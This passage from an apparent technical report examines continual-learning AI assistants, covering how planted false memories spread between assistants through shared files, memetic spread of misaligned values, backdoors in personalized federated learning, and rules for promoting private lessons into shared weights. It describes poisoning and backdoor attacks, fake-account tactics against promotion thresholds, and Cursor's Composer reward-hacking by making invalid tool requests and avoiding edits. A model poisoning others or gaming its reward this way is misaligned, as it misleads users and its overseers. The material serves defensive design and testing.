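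If s is 0.3, the factor is 1.2 and the series grows. After ten rounds of transmission, one seed leads to about 32 cases on average, and growth continues until few new users are left for the implant to reach. A modest improvement in the attack or weakening of the defense can therefore turn a handful of cases into an outbreak.

Even at a factor of 1.2, many chains die out by chance. If each of the four readers independently has a 0.3 chance of infection, the probability q that a chain dies out satisfies q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁴, which gives about 0.6. The chance that ten separate chains all die out is less than 1%. A planted document starts many chains at once, which increases the damage even below the threshold. At a factor of 0.8, the 1,000 users the document poisoned directly would grow to about 5,000 cases in total.

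*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this kind of spread between assistants that had private text memories and no direct contact. Their simulated users only exchanged files and asked the assistants to read, write or edit them. Each of 36 simulated workplaces and social circles of 3 to 12 people received one poisoned file. The false memory reached 38% of assistants when all of them ran GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

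An assistant that read an affected file adopted the false memory with a probability between 0.69 and 1.00. The probability that a file it read was affected was only 0.18 to 0.55, which slowed the spread. In larger simulations with 30 assistants, each assistant affected early on passed the false memory to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. This number later fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out. Just over half of the affected assistants passed the memory to no others, while the fifth that spread it most caused 69% of the transmissions. Checking the most widely read files first would therefore prevent more spread than checking files at random.

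These results are for a capable attacker in favorable conditions. Every assistant in a simulation ran the same model, and the researchers tuned the attack to each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. The main experiments also relied on an outside service run by the attacker. A firewall that allows only approved connections would block this version of the attack, leaving a weaker one in which the attack text degrades with each handover.

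Resets can lower the spread factor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks this factor down into the rate of contact, the time a case stays active, and the probabilities that the text arrives, works and is stored. If a poisoned assistant's text reaches 0.4 new users a day and the implant stays active for ten days, c is 4. A reset that halves the active time lowers c to 2, and with s at 0.3 the factor falls from 1.2 to 0.6. But a reset does not remove files that the assistant has already shared. In one of the larger simulations, which ran for up to 60 time steps, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 steps. Such readers can include assistants that a reset has just cleaned.

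Forecasts of such outbreaks depend heavily on the assumed cleanup rate. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects a spread factor of 21 to 32 for agents with five contacts each if operators clean 5% of the infected agents per round. Its formula gives only about 1.6 to 2.4 if they clean half. Both figures come from a model of a uniform network, not from an observed outbreak. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the spread factor as a quantity to estimate for each deployment, because a benchmark of single transmissions does not measure it. The simple multiplication also assumes that cases are independent and conditions stay steady, but real assistants share servers and login credentials, and defenders react.

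In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They studied ideas that lead an agent to persuade other agents, including in chains where the service wiped each agent's context between sessions and only its files remained. By the same threshold as above, an idea with a transmission probability of 0.2 grows only if each agent meets more than five others. Some ideas survived ten handovers, but harmful ones spread less readily than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the idea that AI systems should dominate humans, while Gemini 3 Flash did not. A short warning in the agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all spread, and the researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

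Papadopoulos and colleagues used open persuasion, which a model can recognize and reject, while the attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* arrived inside files that users had asked their assistants to read. With fast weights, it is also unclear whether a poisoned assistant would reproduce the implant in its writing at all. An implant that only changes which product the assistant recommends, for example, might harm the user without spreading to other assistants.

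### An argument about values

Some researchers worry that models that keep learning after release could spread values among themselves without an attacker. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) argues that developers will probably let such models share memories or weight updates, because passing on lessons only through conversation is inefficient. A value that one running copy of a model acquires could then enter the others directly. The post draws on Alex Mallen, who argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that some values are more likely to spread this way. A copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on to future copies, while a copy that cares only about its current task does not. Mallen thinks that most of these influence-seeking values are dangerous.

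This is a prediction, not an experimental finding. A reply to *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* predicts that selection among text memories during use will be weaker and more benign than selection during training. It argues that if training has not produced power-seeking values, use is very unlikely to produce them. It acknowledges that this argument is less convincing if the developer worked hard to suppress such values in training and did nothing about them afterward. The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues don't settle the question, because the researchers wrote the first instructions and selected the versions that spread best. The experiments do suggest that copying is imprecise, since many ideas became milder as agents retold them.

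Private adapters would remove the direct route for values to spread through shared weight updates. According to the post, assistants learning from each other's outputs might be enough for values to spread, but direct sharing would probably be simpler and more effective. A provider that isolates every adapter but connects all its assistants to one text memory would reopen a direct route, though staff could read the memory's contents.

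## Estimating what is lost when users' learning is never pooled

Isolation blocks useful lessons from passing between users as reliably as it blocks implants. If a thousand programmers each correct the same mistake, a service with private adapters has to learn the correction a thousand times, and it still makes the mistake for the next programmer who signs up. How much is lost depends on how much users have in common and how much each has already taught the model.

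### What Cursor gains from its users

The company behind the code editor Cursor pools what its coding model, Composer, learns from users. It trains Composer with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward, and derives the reward from how users respond. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model. The company converts these into rewards, adjusts all of the model's weights and runs its own tests on the new version. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant regression. A cycle takes about five hours, and Cursor's later product page, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, still advertises several improved versions a day.

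Jackson and colleagues also report an A/B test of Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%.

Cursor applied the method earlier to Tab, the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is

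0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept 303 of 790 and reject 487 instead of 700.

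These are Cursor's own figures, and they compare pooled learning with less learning, not with private learning. To measure how much isolation loses, Cursor would need another group of users whose models each learned just as actively, but from only one person. Those users would presumably still get some of the benefit.

Other improvements are probably too small to learn from one person's data. Jackson and colleagues describe their training signal as noisy and needed large batches to make progress. Suppose that 10% of replies draw a dissatisfied follow-up, and a better version cuts this by 3.13%, to about 9.7%. A tester would need about 140,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A programmer who receives 50 replies a day would need almost eight years to collect that many from one version. This calculation is for testing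 rather than training, but the same noise makes small improvements hard to learn.

Pooling can also spread faults that the training itself creates. Cursor once discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer then learned to make such requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Staff noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. A shift like this stands out in data from many users, but in a single private adapter it would look much like the preference of a user who wants fewer edits.

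According to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor does not train on data from customers who turn on Privacy Mode, so its pool excludes them. If those customers use Composer, they benefit from other people's data without contributing any.

### The argument for learning from everyone

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a broader case for pooling in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). Developers can teach a model to code by having a thousand copies attempt the same task in identical simulated environments. They can't do this for winning a court case or building a business, because each attempt takes place in the real world and may last for years. Much of the evidence about how to do such work therefore appears only when people use the model. Patel estimates that serving users takes 30% to 50% of a lab's computing power, and he considers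 it a waste that models learn nothing from it. He imagines that by the end of 2027, a model could work with someone for a week and, if that person approves of the result, pass on what it learned to the base model that everyone uses.

Patel also thinks a shared training run cannot teach a model everything it needs to learn about each organization. He doubts private weights because gradient updates require many examples and a single session supplies too few. He argues this is why products such as Tab learn the same thing from all their users.

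He discusses one possible remedy, on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that still has the whole session in its context window acts as the teacher. Training adjusts the weights so that the model makes similar predictions without the session in view. This gives a training signal at every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning may give only one reward for an entire session. If the method works, private adapters could benefit more than pooled weights, because they have less data to learn from.

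Patel acknowledges the possible reply that a model may not need to update its weights at all if six months of work fit into its context window. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* makes a similar suggestion and puts the growth in context lengths at 30 times per year, but warns that long contexts could be slow and expensive. One reason is the memory they need. In Patel's example, the key-value cache of Meta's Llama 3 70B grows by 320 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens would take up about 320 gigabytes without compression.

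He also doubts that written notes can replace learning in the weights. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he imagines a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries it once and leaves notes for the next. He argues that no student will play well on the first try, however good the notes become.

Even if long contexts and private memories work as well as their supporters hope, they address only part of Patel's argument. They can preserve everything one user has shown the model, but they can't add what only other users have shown it, so they can replace a private adapter better than they can replace pooling.

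Patel expects commercial pressure to pool users' learning, because the provider with the most users would improve fastest and might offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions. He also asks how such a provider would keep users from planting backdoors in the shared model, but offers no solution. Giving each user a private copy of the full weights would avoid that problem, but he roughly estimates that serving one person from a separate copy could be more than 100 times less efficient, because the server could not batch that person's requests with anyone else's. Low-rank adapters avoid most of this inefficiency, but may be too small to store everything a model could learn on the job.

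### How many examples one user needs

A simple statistical model shows when a user's own data are enough. Suppose the assistant has to learn one number for each user, such as how detailed that person likes answers to be. Each interaction provides a noisy sample of the number. Let n be the number of samples per user, v the variance of the noise, and t the variance of the true numbers between users. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

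If the assistant averages only one user's samples, its expected squared error is

private error = v/n

If it averages the samples of all m users and gives everyone the same answer, the error is

pooled error = t(1 − 1/m) + v/(mn)

With many users, the second term almost disappears and the pooled error is about t. Pooling removes the noise, but treats everyone as the average user. Subtracting one error from the other gives

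private error − pooled error = (1 − 1/m)(v/n − t)

Pooling is therefore better as long as n is below v/t. With v = 1 and t = 0.05, the two methods are equally good at 20 samples. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of users, so at 50 samples per person, pooling is worse whether a service has a hundred users or a billion.

The crossover can also differ between users. Someone whose preference is two standard deviations from the average has a pooled error of about 4t, or 0.2. That person is better off with private learning after only five samples.

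This comparison is too harsh on private learning, because a private adapter starts from a frozen model that already has sensible defaults. Suppose the default differs from the average user's preference by b. A new user's expected error is then t + b² until the model has learned something. If the assistant combines the default with the user's own samples, and gives each the best possible weight, the error is

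1 / (n/v + 1/(t + b²))

The table uses the same values as before and a default that is off by 0.3.

| Samples per user | Own samples only | Own samples and default | Pooled, many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no estimate | 0.140 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.123 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.050 |

With the default as a starting point, private learning overtakes pooling after 13 samples instead of 20. If the default matched the average user exactly, pooling would never be better. Most of the loss from isolation in this example therefore comes from a default that doesn't fit the product's users.

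A provider can estimate v and t from a group of volunteers without pooling anyone else's data. The variation within each volunteer's samples gives v, and the variance of the volunteers' averages is about t + v/n. If each volunteer gives 50 samples, v is 1 and the averages have a variance of 0.07, then t is 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.05. A real adapter learns many things, each with its own v and t. Better training methods can also move the crossover. If self-distillation extracted twice as much information from each session, v would halve and the crossover would fall from 20 samples to 10.

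### Why one of the two extremes is always nearly optimal

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, proved a more general result. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data, and a server combines their updates. The theorem compares averaging everything into one model with training a separate model for each user. Let N be the total number of samples from m users, so that each has about n = N/m. Let R² be the average squared distance between the users' ideal parameters and the average of those parameters. It plays the role of t. Ignoring constant factors, the two methods have errors of at most

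pooled: 1/N + R²

private: 1/n

Chen and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee an error more than a constant factor below the smaller of these two. Pooling is therefore rate-optimal when R² is at most 1/n, meaning that no other method's worst-case error shrinks faster as data grows. Private training is rate-optimal when R² is at least 1/n.

A constant factor can still matter a lot to a user. In the one-number example, suppose the default matches the average user. At 20 samples, private learning and pooling each have an error of 0.05, while combining the user's samples with the default gives an error of 0.025. Halving the error is consistent with the theorem because two is a constant factor. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that one of the two extremes is good enough in practice.

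The theorem requires the loss to be bounded, smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. It also assumes that users have similar amounts of data and that the number of users grows no faster than some power of the number of samples per user. Language models don't have convex losses, and some people use an assistant a hundred times as much as others. Designers therefore can't take a threshold directly from the theorem, but they can use it to decide what to measure, namely how different users are and how much data each one provides.

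Chen and colleagues suggest training with and without pooling and keeping whichever version makes fewer errors on new data. A provider could run this comparison on volunteers and leave everyone else's adapters isolated. It should also compare the results for individual users, since the average error can be low even when the error is high for people with unusual needs.

### Tastes, conventions and facts

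How soon private learning overtakes pooling depends on the kind of knowledge. Users disagree about tone, length and formatting, so t is large. If t is 0.5 and v is still 1, private learning overtakes pooling after two samples. The correct name of a function in a software library is the same for everyone, so t is close to zero. If t is 0.0001, private learning needs 10,000 samples to catch up, far more than most users will ever provide about one function.

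House style falls between the two, because colleagues share it but other companies do not. Suppose the variance is 0.3 between companies and only 0.01 between people in the same company. With five samples per person, private learning has an error of 0.2, pooling across all companies has an error of about 0.31, and pooling within a team of 200 has an error of about 0.011. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations, which would suit this kind of knowledge.

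GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, already separates user preferences from facts about a repository (a software project's shared files) in its text memory. According to GitHub's documentation, a user's preferences affect only that person's interactions, while everyone with Copilot Memory who works on a repository can benefit from facts about it. GitHub (2026) gives the example of a version number that must match in three files. If Copilot learns this while reviewing an experienced developer's work, it can later warn a newcomer who changes only one of them.

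In GitHub's own A/B tests, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without it. Positive feedback on its code reviews rose from 75% to 77%. These tests compared memory with no memory, and the memory was stored as text rather than in weights. They still suggest that an assistant can gain a lot from sharing memory only within one project.

Staff can add facts and bug fixes to the next version of the shared model, or to a reference text that the assistant reads, without pooled training, so isolation delays these corrections but doesn't prevent them. Suppose a mistake affects 100,000 users, each of whom encounters it once every 30 days and loses five minutes each time. If the fix arrives after a week, they lose about 1,940 hours. With a five-hour retraining cycle like Cursor's, they would lose about 58 hours if one cycle was enough to learn the fix. A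 provider can shorten the delay by releasing urgent corrections separately from large updates.

### New users and rare events

Users with no history lose the most under isolation, because a private adapter has nothing to learn from. The One PEFT Per User experiments tested the 100 users with the longest histories, so they provide little evidence about new users. In the one-number example, a new user has an expected error of 0.14 with the frozen default and 0.05 with a pooled estimate. A full reset puts an established user back in this position unless the service can rebuild the adapter from safe material.

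Data from volunteers could remove most of the difference in this example. If 1,000 representative volunteers each contribute five samples, the expected squared error in the new default is (0.05 + 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.00025, compared with 0.09 before. A new user's error then falls from 0.14 to just over 0.05, almost as low as if everyone had contributed. But the volunteers have to resemble the actual users, and the provider has to check their data.

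The service can also ask new users directly. A clear answer to "How much detail do you want?" is much less noisy than a guess from their behavior. If its noise variance is 0.1 instead of 1, one answer gives as much information as ten ordinary samples and reduces the error from 0.14 to 0.058, even with the old default. Questions work less well for preferences that people can't describe, such as the rhythm of their sentences.

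Lessons from rare events are harder to replace, because a small group of volunteers may never encounter those events. If a failure occurs in one session out of 100,000, someone with ten sessions a month would encounter it about once every 833 years, so a private adapter will practically never learn to avoid it. Among a million such users, it would occur about 100 times a month. Pooled training could learn from those cases even if nobody reported them, for example by recording that users undid the assistant's edit.

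A service that isolates each user's weight updates can still collect error reports and count how often users undo a certain kind of edit. Staff can then reproduce the failure and release a fix. This works for a crash or an incorrect dose in a medical answer. It works less well for the skills Patel has in mind, such as knowing when to settle a lawsuit, because nobody can write a short test for good judgment. To teach those skills, a provider that refuses to pool users' learning would have to recruit experienced people, let the model work with them and train on their sessions.

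## Sharing part of what is learned between users

A provider can also share some of what users teach a model and keep the rest private. It might average certain layers across users, mix each private model with a pooled one, or build private adapters from common parts. New users then benefit from what the model learned from others, but the noninterference proof no longer holds. Most measurements of how much protection remains come from image classifiers. Researchers have tested the newer language-model designs mainly for quality and storage.

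### Keeping some layers private

In ordinary federated learning, a server averages updates from users' devices into one model for everyone. Personalized federated learning gives each user a different model. With full sharing, the server still averages every weight, and each device then adapts the averaged model to its own data. With partial sharing, the server averages only some layers, and the rest stay on each device.

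In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether personalization also stops backdoors. They ran 600 experiments on image classifiers, using four backdoor attacks and six personalization methods. One attacker among 100 or 200 users added a trigger to some of their own training pictures and took part in every tenth round of training. The researchers measured how often the trigger worked on other users' models.

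With ordinary federated averaging and the larger of two networks, the strongest attack succeeded 97.5% of the time. Methods that share the whole network gave little or no protection. One of them, pFedMe, looked more resistant at first, but the attack's success rate rose by 15% when users trained for longer between rounds. Partial sharing worked much better. FedRep shares the layers that turn a picture into features but keeps private the final layer, which turns features into an answer. With FedRep, the strongest attack succeeded less than 20% of the time and the others less than 10%. The attacks barely changed accuracy on ordinary pictures under full or partial sharing, so checking accuracy would not have revealed them.

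FedRep's shared layers had still learned the backdoor. When Qin and colleagues mapped the features, most pictures with the trigger formed a single cluster, but the honest users' final layers had never learned to connect that cluster with the attacker's answer. Suppose a shared feature is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker's final layer multiplies it by 5 and adds the result to the score for "airplane". An honest user's training pictures never activate the feature, so that user's final layer keeps its starting weight of, say, 0.1, and the trigger barely changes the score.

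This protection depends on users having different data. FedBN shares everything except the batch normalization layers. On the larger network, it kept the success rates of all four attacks below 20% when users had different kinds of pictures. When everyone's pictures came from the same mix, their private layers became more alike and FedBN gave no protection against the strongest attack. Colleagues who use an assistant for the same work may also have similar data.

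Qin and colleagues also tried to repair models after ordinary federated training by retraining the final layer on a user's own clean pictures. This did little unless they first reset the layer to random values, which removed the learned connection to the trigger. With the larger network, the strongest attack succeeded 97.4% of the time without the reset and 47.2% with it, while accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 78.1% to 81.1%. With the smaller network, the reset cut the attack's success rate from 77.1% to 13.8%.

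### Attacks designed for personalized models

A year later, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, tested an attack designed to survive personalization. Ten of the 100 users were attackers. The attack succeeded 82.7% to 100% of the time across ten personalization methods and four datasets, three of pictures and one of network traffic. With FedRep, the success rate was at least 93.3%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs never fell by more than 3.4 percentage points. The attack still succeeded 73.8% to 99.9% of the time on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, against four filters that the server can use to discard or limit suspicious updates.

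These results are compatible with those of Qin and colleagues, who tested a single attacker and older attacks. The number of attackers seems to matter even when the attack is not specially designed. In the simplest attack that Lyu and colleagues used for comparison, the ten attackers each trained on poisoned pictures independently. This attack succeeded 59.8% of the time with FedRep on CIFAR-10, but the two studies used different triggers, so the extra attackers may not explain the whole difference between their results. *DCInject* (2026) reports another attack on personalized federated learning, with higher success rates than earlier ones on four image datasets. Partial sharing therefore makes attacks harder, but a designer cannot treat it as isolation.

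*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to pooled fast weights. Ten users' image classifiers adapted to incoming pictures at test time, and a server averaged their updates. Five of the users were attackers who poisoned half of their own pictures. The table gives the accuracy of two adaptation methods on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small corrupted pictures in 100 classes.

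| Design | No attackers | Honest users under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 54.28% | 53.24% |
| TENT, each user separate | 68.59% | 67.18% |
| TENT, updates averaged | 68.13% | 55.15% |
| CoTTA, each user separate | 66.24% | 61.73% |
| CoTTA, updates averaged | 65.94% | 50.67% |

Averaging brought no benefit even without attackers. Under attack, it lowered accuracy for honest TENT users by about 12 percentage points compared with keeping their updates separate, and CoTTA users did worse than they would have with frozen weights. Two averaging methods that personalize the result did no better than the plain average, at 55.16% and 55.39% with TENT.

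Frozen weights cannot learn from poison, so the one-point drop in the first row probably arises because one column covers all ten users and the other covers only the five honest ones. This difference would also explain most of the drop for separate TENT users, but the 4.5-point drop for separate CoTTA users is too large to explain this way. The test also favored the attackers because they made up half of all users.

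### How much to share when some users are attackers

Instead of splitting the layers, a service can blend a private estimate with a pooled one. In the earlier error model, a user with five noisy samples had a private error of 0.2, and the average of many users had an error of 0.05. Let P be the private error, Q the pooled error and w the share of the blend that comes from the pool. The private error comes from noise in the user's own samples, while the pooled error comes from the user's distance from the average. The two are therefore nearly independent, and the error of the blend is

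error = (1 − w)²P + w²Q

The error is smallest when w = P / (P + Q), where it equals PQ / (P + Q). With the values above, the best share is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 and the error is 0.04, slightly lower than with pooling alone.

Now suppose 5% of accounts belong to attackers, and each of those accounts contributes a value 10 too high. The average rises by 0.5, which adds a squared bias of 0.25 to the pooled error.

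| | Private error | Pooled error | Best pooled share | Error of best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| With attackers | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

The blend is still better than private learning, but only if the service reduces the share. At the old share of 0.8, the error under attack is 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.2, the same as if the user had learned alone.

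Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, derived how far to reduce the share when the server uses a robust average, such as one that discards the most extreme values. Let a be the user's private error, d² the squared distance between this user's true value and the honest average, and Δ² the mean of those squared distances over all honest users. The number κ measures how far attackers can pull the robust average. With many honest users, the recommended pooled share is approximately

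w = a / ((1 + κ)a + d² + κΔ²)

The formula minimizes an upper limit on the error, not the error itself. When Allouah and colleagues compared the formula with simulations, they set κ to f / (n − 2f), where f is the number of attackers among n users. The values in the table come from the formula with a = 0.2 and Δ² = 0.05. The typical user has d² = 0.05, and the unusual user, two standard deviations from the average, has d² = 0.2.

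| Attackers | κ | Pooled share, typical user | Pooled share, unusual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

In a simulation with 600 users, 150 of them attackers, sharing the right proportion of what was learned halved the error compared with private learning. The researchers also trained classifiers for 20 users. With nine attackers, full sharing gave accuracy below 50%, even with the robust average. With three or six attackers and little data per user, partial sharing gave the best accuracy on handwritten digits.

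For classifiers with two possible answers, Allouah and colleagues obtained a second formula, which leaves out constants and is limited to values between 0 and 1:

w ≈ (√(c/m) − Φ) / ((f/n) × G²)

Here c measures the model's complexity, m is the number of examples per user, Φ is the difference between this user's data and everyone else's, and G² measures how much honest users' gradients disagree. If √(c/m) is 0.1, Φ is 0.06, G² is 1 and 10% of users are attackers, the share is 0.4. Doubling the attackers to 20% halves it to 0.2. If Φ is 0.12, the share is zero because other people's data are too different to help this user. Like the theorem of Chen and colleagues, the derivation assumes a convex loss, so a designer can use the formula to judge whether the share should rise or fall, but not to set its value.

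Both formulas use average error, which a behavior that appears only on a trigger barely changes. Suppose a backdoor causes a squared error of 100 on one input in 10,000 and none otherwise. It adds only 0.01 to the pooled error and lowers the best share in the simple model from 0.8 to 0.77, so the user would still receive most of the backdoor.

Giving the pooled model a smaller share does not reliably disable a backdoor either. Suppose a backdoor raises the toy memory's weight from 1 to 3 in the pooled model and works whenever the weight is above 1.5. If a user has a clean private weight of 1 and the pooled share is 0.4, the blended weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so the backdoor still works.

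### Building adapters from common parts

Language-model systems share parts of adapters between users mainly to save storage and help new users. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) introduced PER-PCS, which builds a new user's adapter from pieces of other users' adapters, and tested it on Llama-2-7B.

1. The service sorts potential sharers into 50 clusters by their histories, picks the most active person in each cluster and trains a private LoRA for that person.
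2. It cuts each LoRA into pieces, one for each place where the adapter modifies the model, and trains a small gate that indicates which inputs a piece suits.
3. It runs the new user's history through the model and, at each layer, selects the pieces whose gates match best.
4. It adds the selected pieces together with different weights. For each new user, it stores only the list of pieces and their weights.

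On text classification, PER-PCS reached 99.28% of the performance of OPPU's separately trained adapters, with 38 times less storage and 7 times less computation. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger gap on movie tagging, where accuracy was 50.3% for PER-PCS, 61.9% for OPPU and 47.0% without personalization.

Tan and colleagues did not test a malicious sharer, but they warn that bias in one person's data could spread through the community. If each new adapter took one piece in each of 32 layers, each time from one of 50 sharers picked at random, the chance of avoiding a particular sharer in every layer would be (49/50)³², or about 52%. A single bad sharer would therefore contribute to about 48% of new adapters. In practice the gates choose the pieces, so the share could be larger or smaller. It is also unclear whether an implant would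 survive when the method separates its pieces and mixes them with other people's.

Choosing the most active user in each cluster is risky, because an attacker can be very active. The experiments suggest that a provider can be more selective. Performance was similar under three ways of choosing sharers and remained good when each sharer contributed only 20% of their pieces. In product rating, it was best with just 30 sharers. A provider could therefore use a few dozen people whose data it has checked. If one of them later turns out to be hostile, the provider can use the stored lists to find every adapter that contains that person's pieces.

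Sui and colleagues studied how much of a private adapter is specific to its user. They trained adapters for one group of users and looked for directions that the adapters' changes to the model had in common. Measured by the sum of squares, 32 directions (0.8% of the possible number) captured 54.1% to 67.9% of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with 0.78% for random directions. More than half of what each private adapter stored was therefore structure it shared with other users' adapters.

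Their own method, LINEUP, trains this common structure once, as a bank of 32 shared factors, each a small low-rank correction. For every request, it uses the person's history and the request itself to choose four factors. It trains only eight weights (16 bytes) for each person, while an OPPU adapter has about 4.19 million weights. LINEUP still did better than OPPU on movie tagging, with 64.5% accuracy. For new users with only one item of history, it sorted news articles with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for OPPU.

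This division limits what an attacker can write into one user's trained state. Eight 16-bit numbers hold 128 bits, too few to store a 20-character email address at eight bits per character. Poisoned text in the user's history could still influence which factors the model uses, so it would have to be deleted.

The shared bank is a more attractive target because, as with a hypernetwork that generates adapters, anyone whose data helped train it may affect every user. FedRep's protection probably does not apply here, because the shared factors change the model's computation directly, without a large private layer that must be trained to use them. Each request also helps determine which factors are used, so a poisoned factor could stay inactive in ordinary tests and affect only certain requests. Sui and colleagues mention manipulated histories as a risk, but their main experiments measure quality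 and storage. A provider could reduce the risk by training the bank on data from volunteers it has checked.

### When a private lesson may become a shared one

Promotion means moving something that a model has learned in private state into weights that other users share. A service might want to do this when many people have corrected the same mistake. But *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the answers can change a language model for everyone if the provider trains on the ratings. A few hundred examples had measurable effects, which persisted when the examples were diluted with honest ratings. A service that promotes lessons therefore needs rules for promotion. The rules that follow are supported by reasoning from such experiments, not by direct tests of promotion.

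An obvious rule is to share a lesson only after the model has learned it from several independent users. This blocks an attacker with one account and filters out personal quirks, but it also delays lessons from rare events. If the rule requires five users and the service has 10 million sessions a month, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would affect enough users in about a day and a half. A failure that occurs once in 10 million would take about five months.

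An attacker can defeat a simple count of users with fake accounts. If an account costs $2 to create, meeting a threshold of 250 users costs $500. Robust averages have the same weakness. The median fails once attackers supply half of the values, and Allouah and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are hostile. An attacker only needs to outnumber the users who contribute on one subject. If 20 honest people use an obscure software library, 21 fake accounts form a majority on it, even in a service with a million users.

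The service should therefore count something harder to produce than accounts. For example, it could give each paying organization one vote and ignore accounts that are new or have little ordinary use. This makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because attackers can still buy or steal established accounts.

Real users may also not be independent sources. If 1,000 people's assistants learn a false payment address from the same planted document, counting users makes it look as if 1,000 people independently confirmed the address. The service should trace each lesson to its source and count those people as one. This requires the same record of outside documents that helps staff find everyone affected by a poisoned file.

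A delay between collecting lessons and training on them gives the provider time to find fake accounts. Suppose attackers have contributed 300 poisoned conversations, and the provider identifies 80% of the fake accounts within a month. If it hasn't yet trained on the conversations, it can discard those from the identified accounts, leaving only 60 of the 300 in the training data. A five-hour cycle like Cursor's leaves little time for this. Waiting also delays useful corrections, so staff may have to release urgent ones separately.

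Staged release limits the damage from harmful changes that get through. If the provider gives the new version to a random 1% of users for two days, about 6,700 of the 10 million monthly sessions use it, compared with about 667,000 over the same two days in a full release. The trial should reveal faults that affect many conversations. It is weaker against a backdoor, because an attacker who controls when the trigger appears can wait until everyone has the new version.

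Rolling back a poisoned release requires restoring the private adapters as well as the shared weights. Adapters trained after the release are corrections to the new weights and may not suit the old ones. They may also have learned the implant from the poisoned model's answers, in which case restoring the shared weights would not remove it from them. The provider should save matching snapshots of the shared weights and the adapters, and retrain each adapter from its snapshot on text that excludes those answers.

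Limiting a pool to one organization reduces several of these problems. An administrator decides who joins, so an outsider cannot easily add accounts, and an implant cannot leave the organization through the weights. Users still get much of the benefit of sharing for knowledge such as house style. But one compromised account can still affect every colleague. A lesson that is safe inside one company should also pass the full set of checks again before it is shared with another.

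## Testing that isolation and resets work

A reviewer can test an isolated service by planting a marker, which is a harmless fact or habit, in one user's session and then looking for it where it should never appear. For instance, the reviewer could give user A's session several short texts about an invented river, the Vellin, that flows past a town called Copper Lantern. The model cannot have learned this anywhere else, so if user B's session names the town, the information came from A's session.

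The reviewer first has to confirm that the marker works by checking that A's own session still names the town after the texts have left the context window. Then, in a test copy of the service, the reviewer should break the isolation by giving A and B the same fast weights, and confirm that B's session names the town. Without these checks, B's failure to name the town in the real test might only mean that the model never learned the marker. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, similarly measures safety controls by comparing results with the control off and on.

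### Test 1: one user's writes and another user's outputs

1. Run B's fixed prompts alone and record the probability of each token in the reply.
2. Run the same prompts in batches with A's requests while A's session reads ordinary text with writes switched off. Repeat this several hundred times with different text.
3. Run them again, many times, while A's session reads the marker texts and writes them into its fast weights.
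4. Check whether B's probabilities moved further from their step 1 values in step 3 than in step 2.

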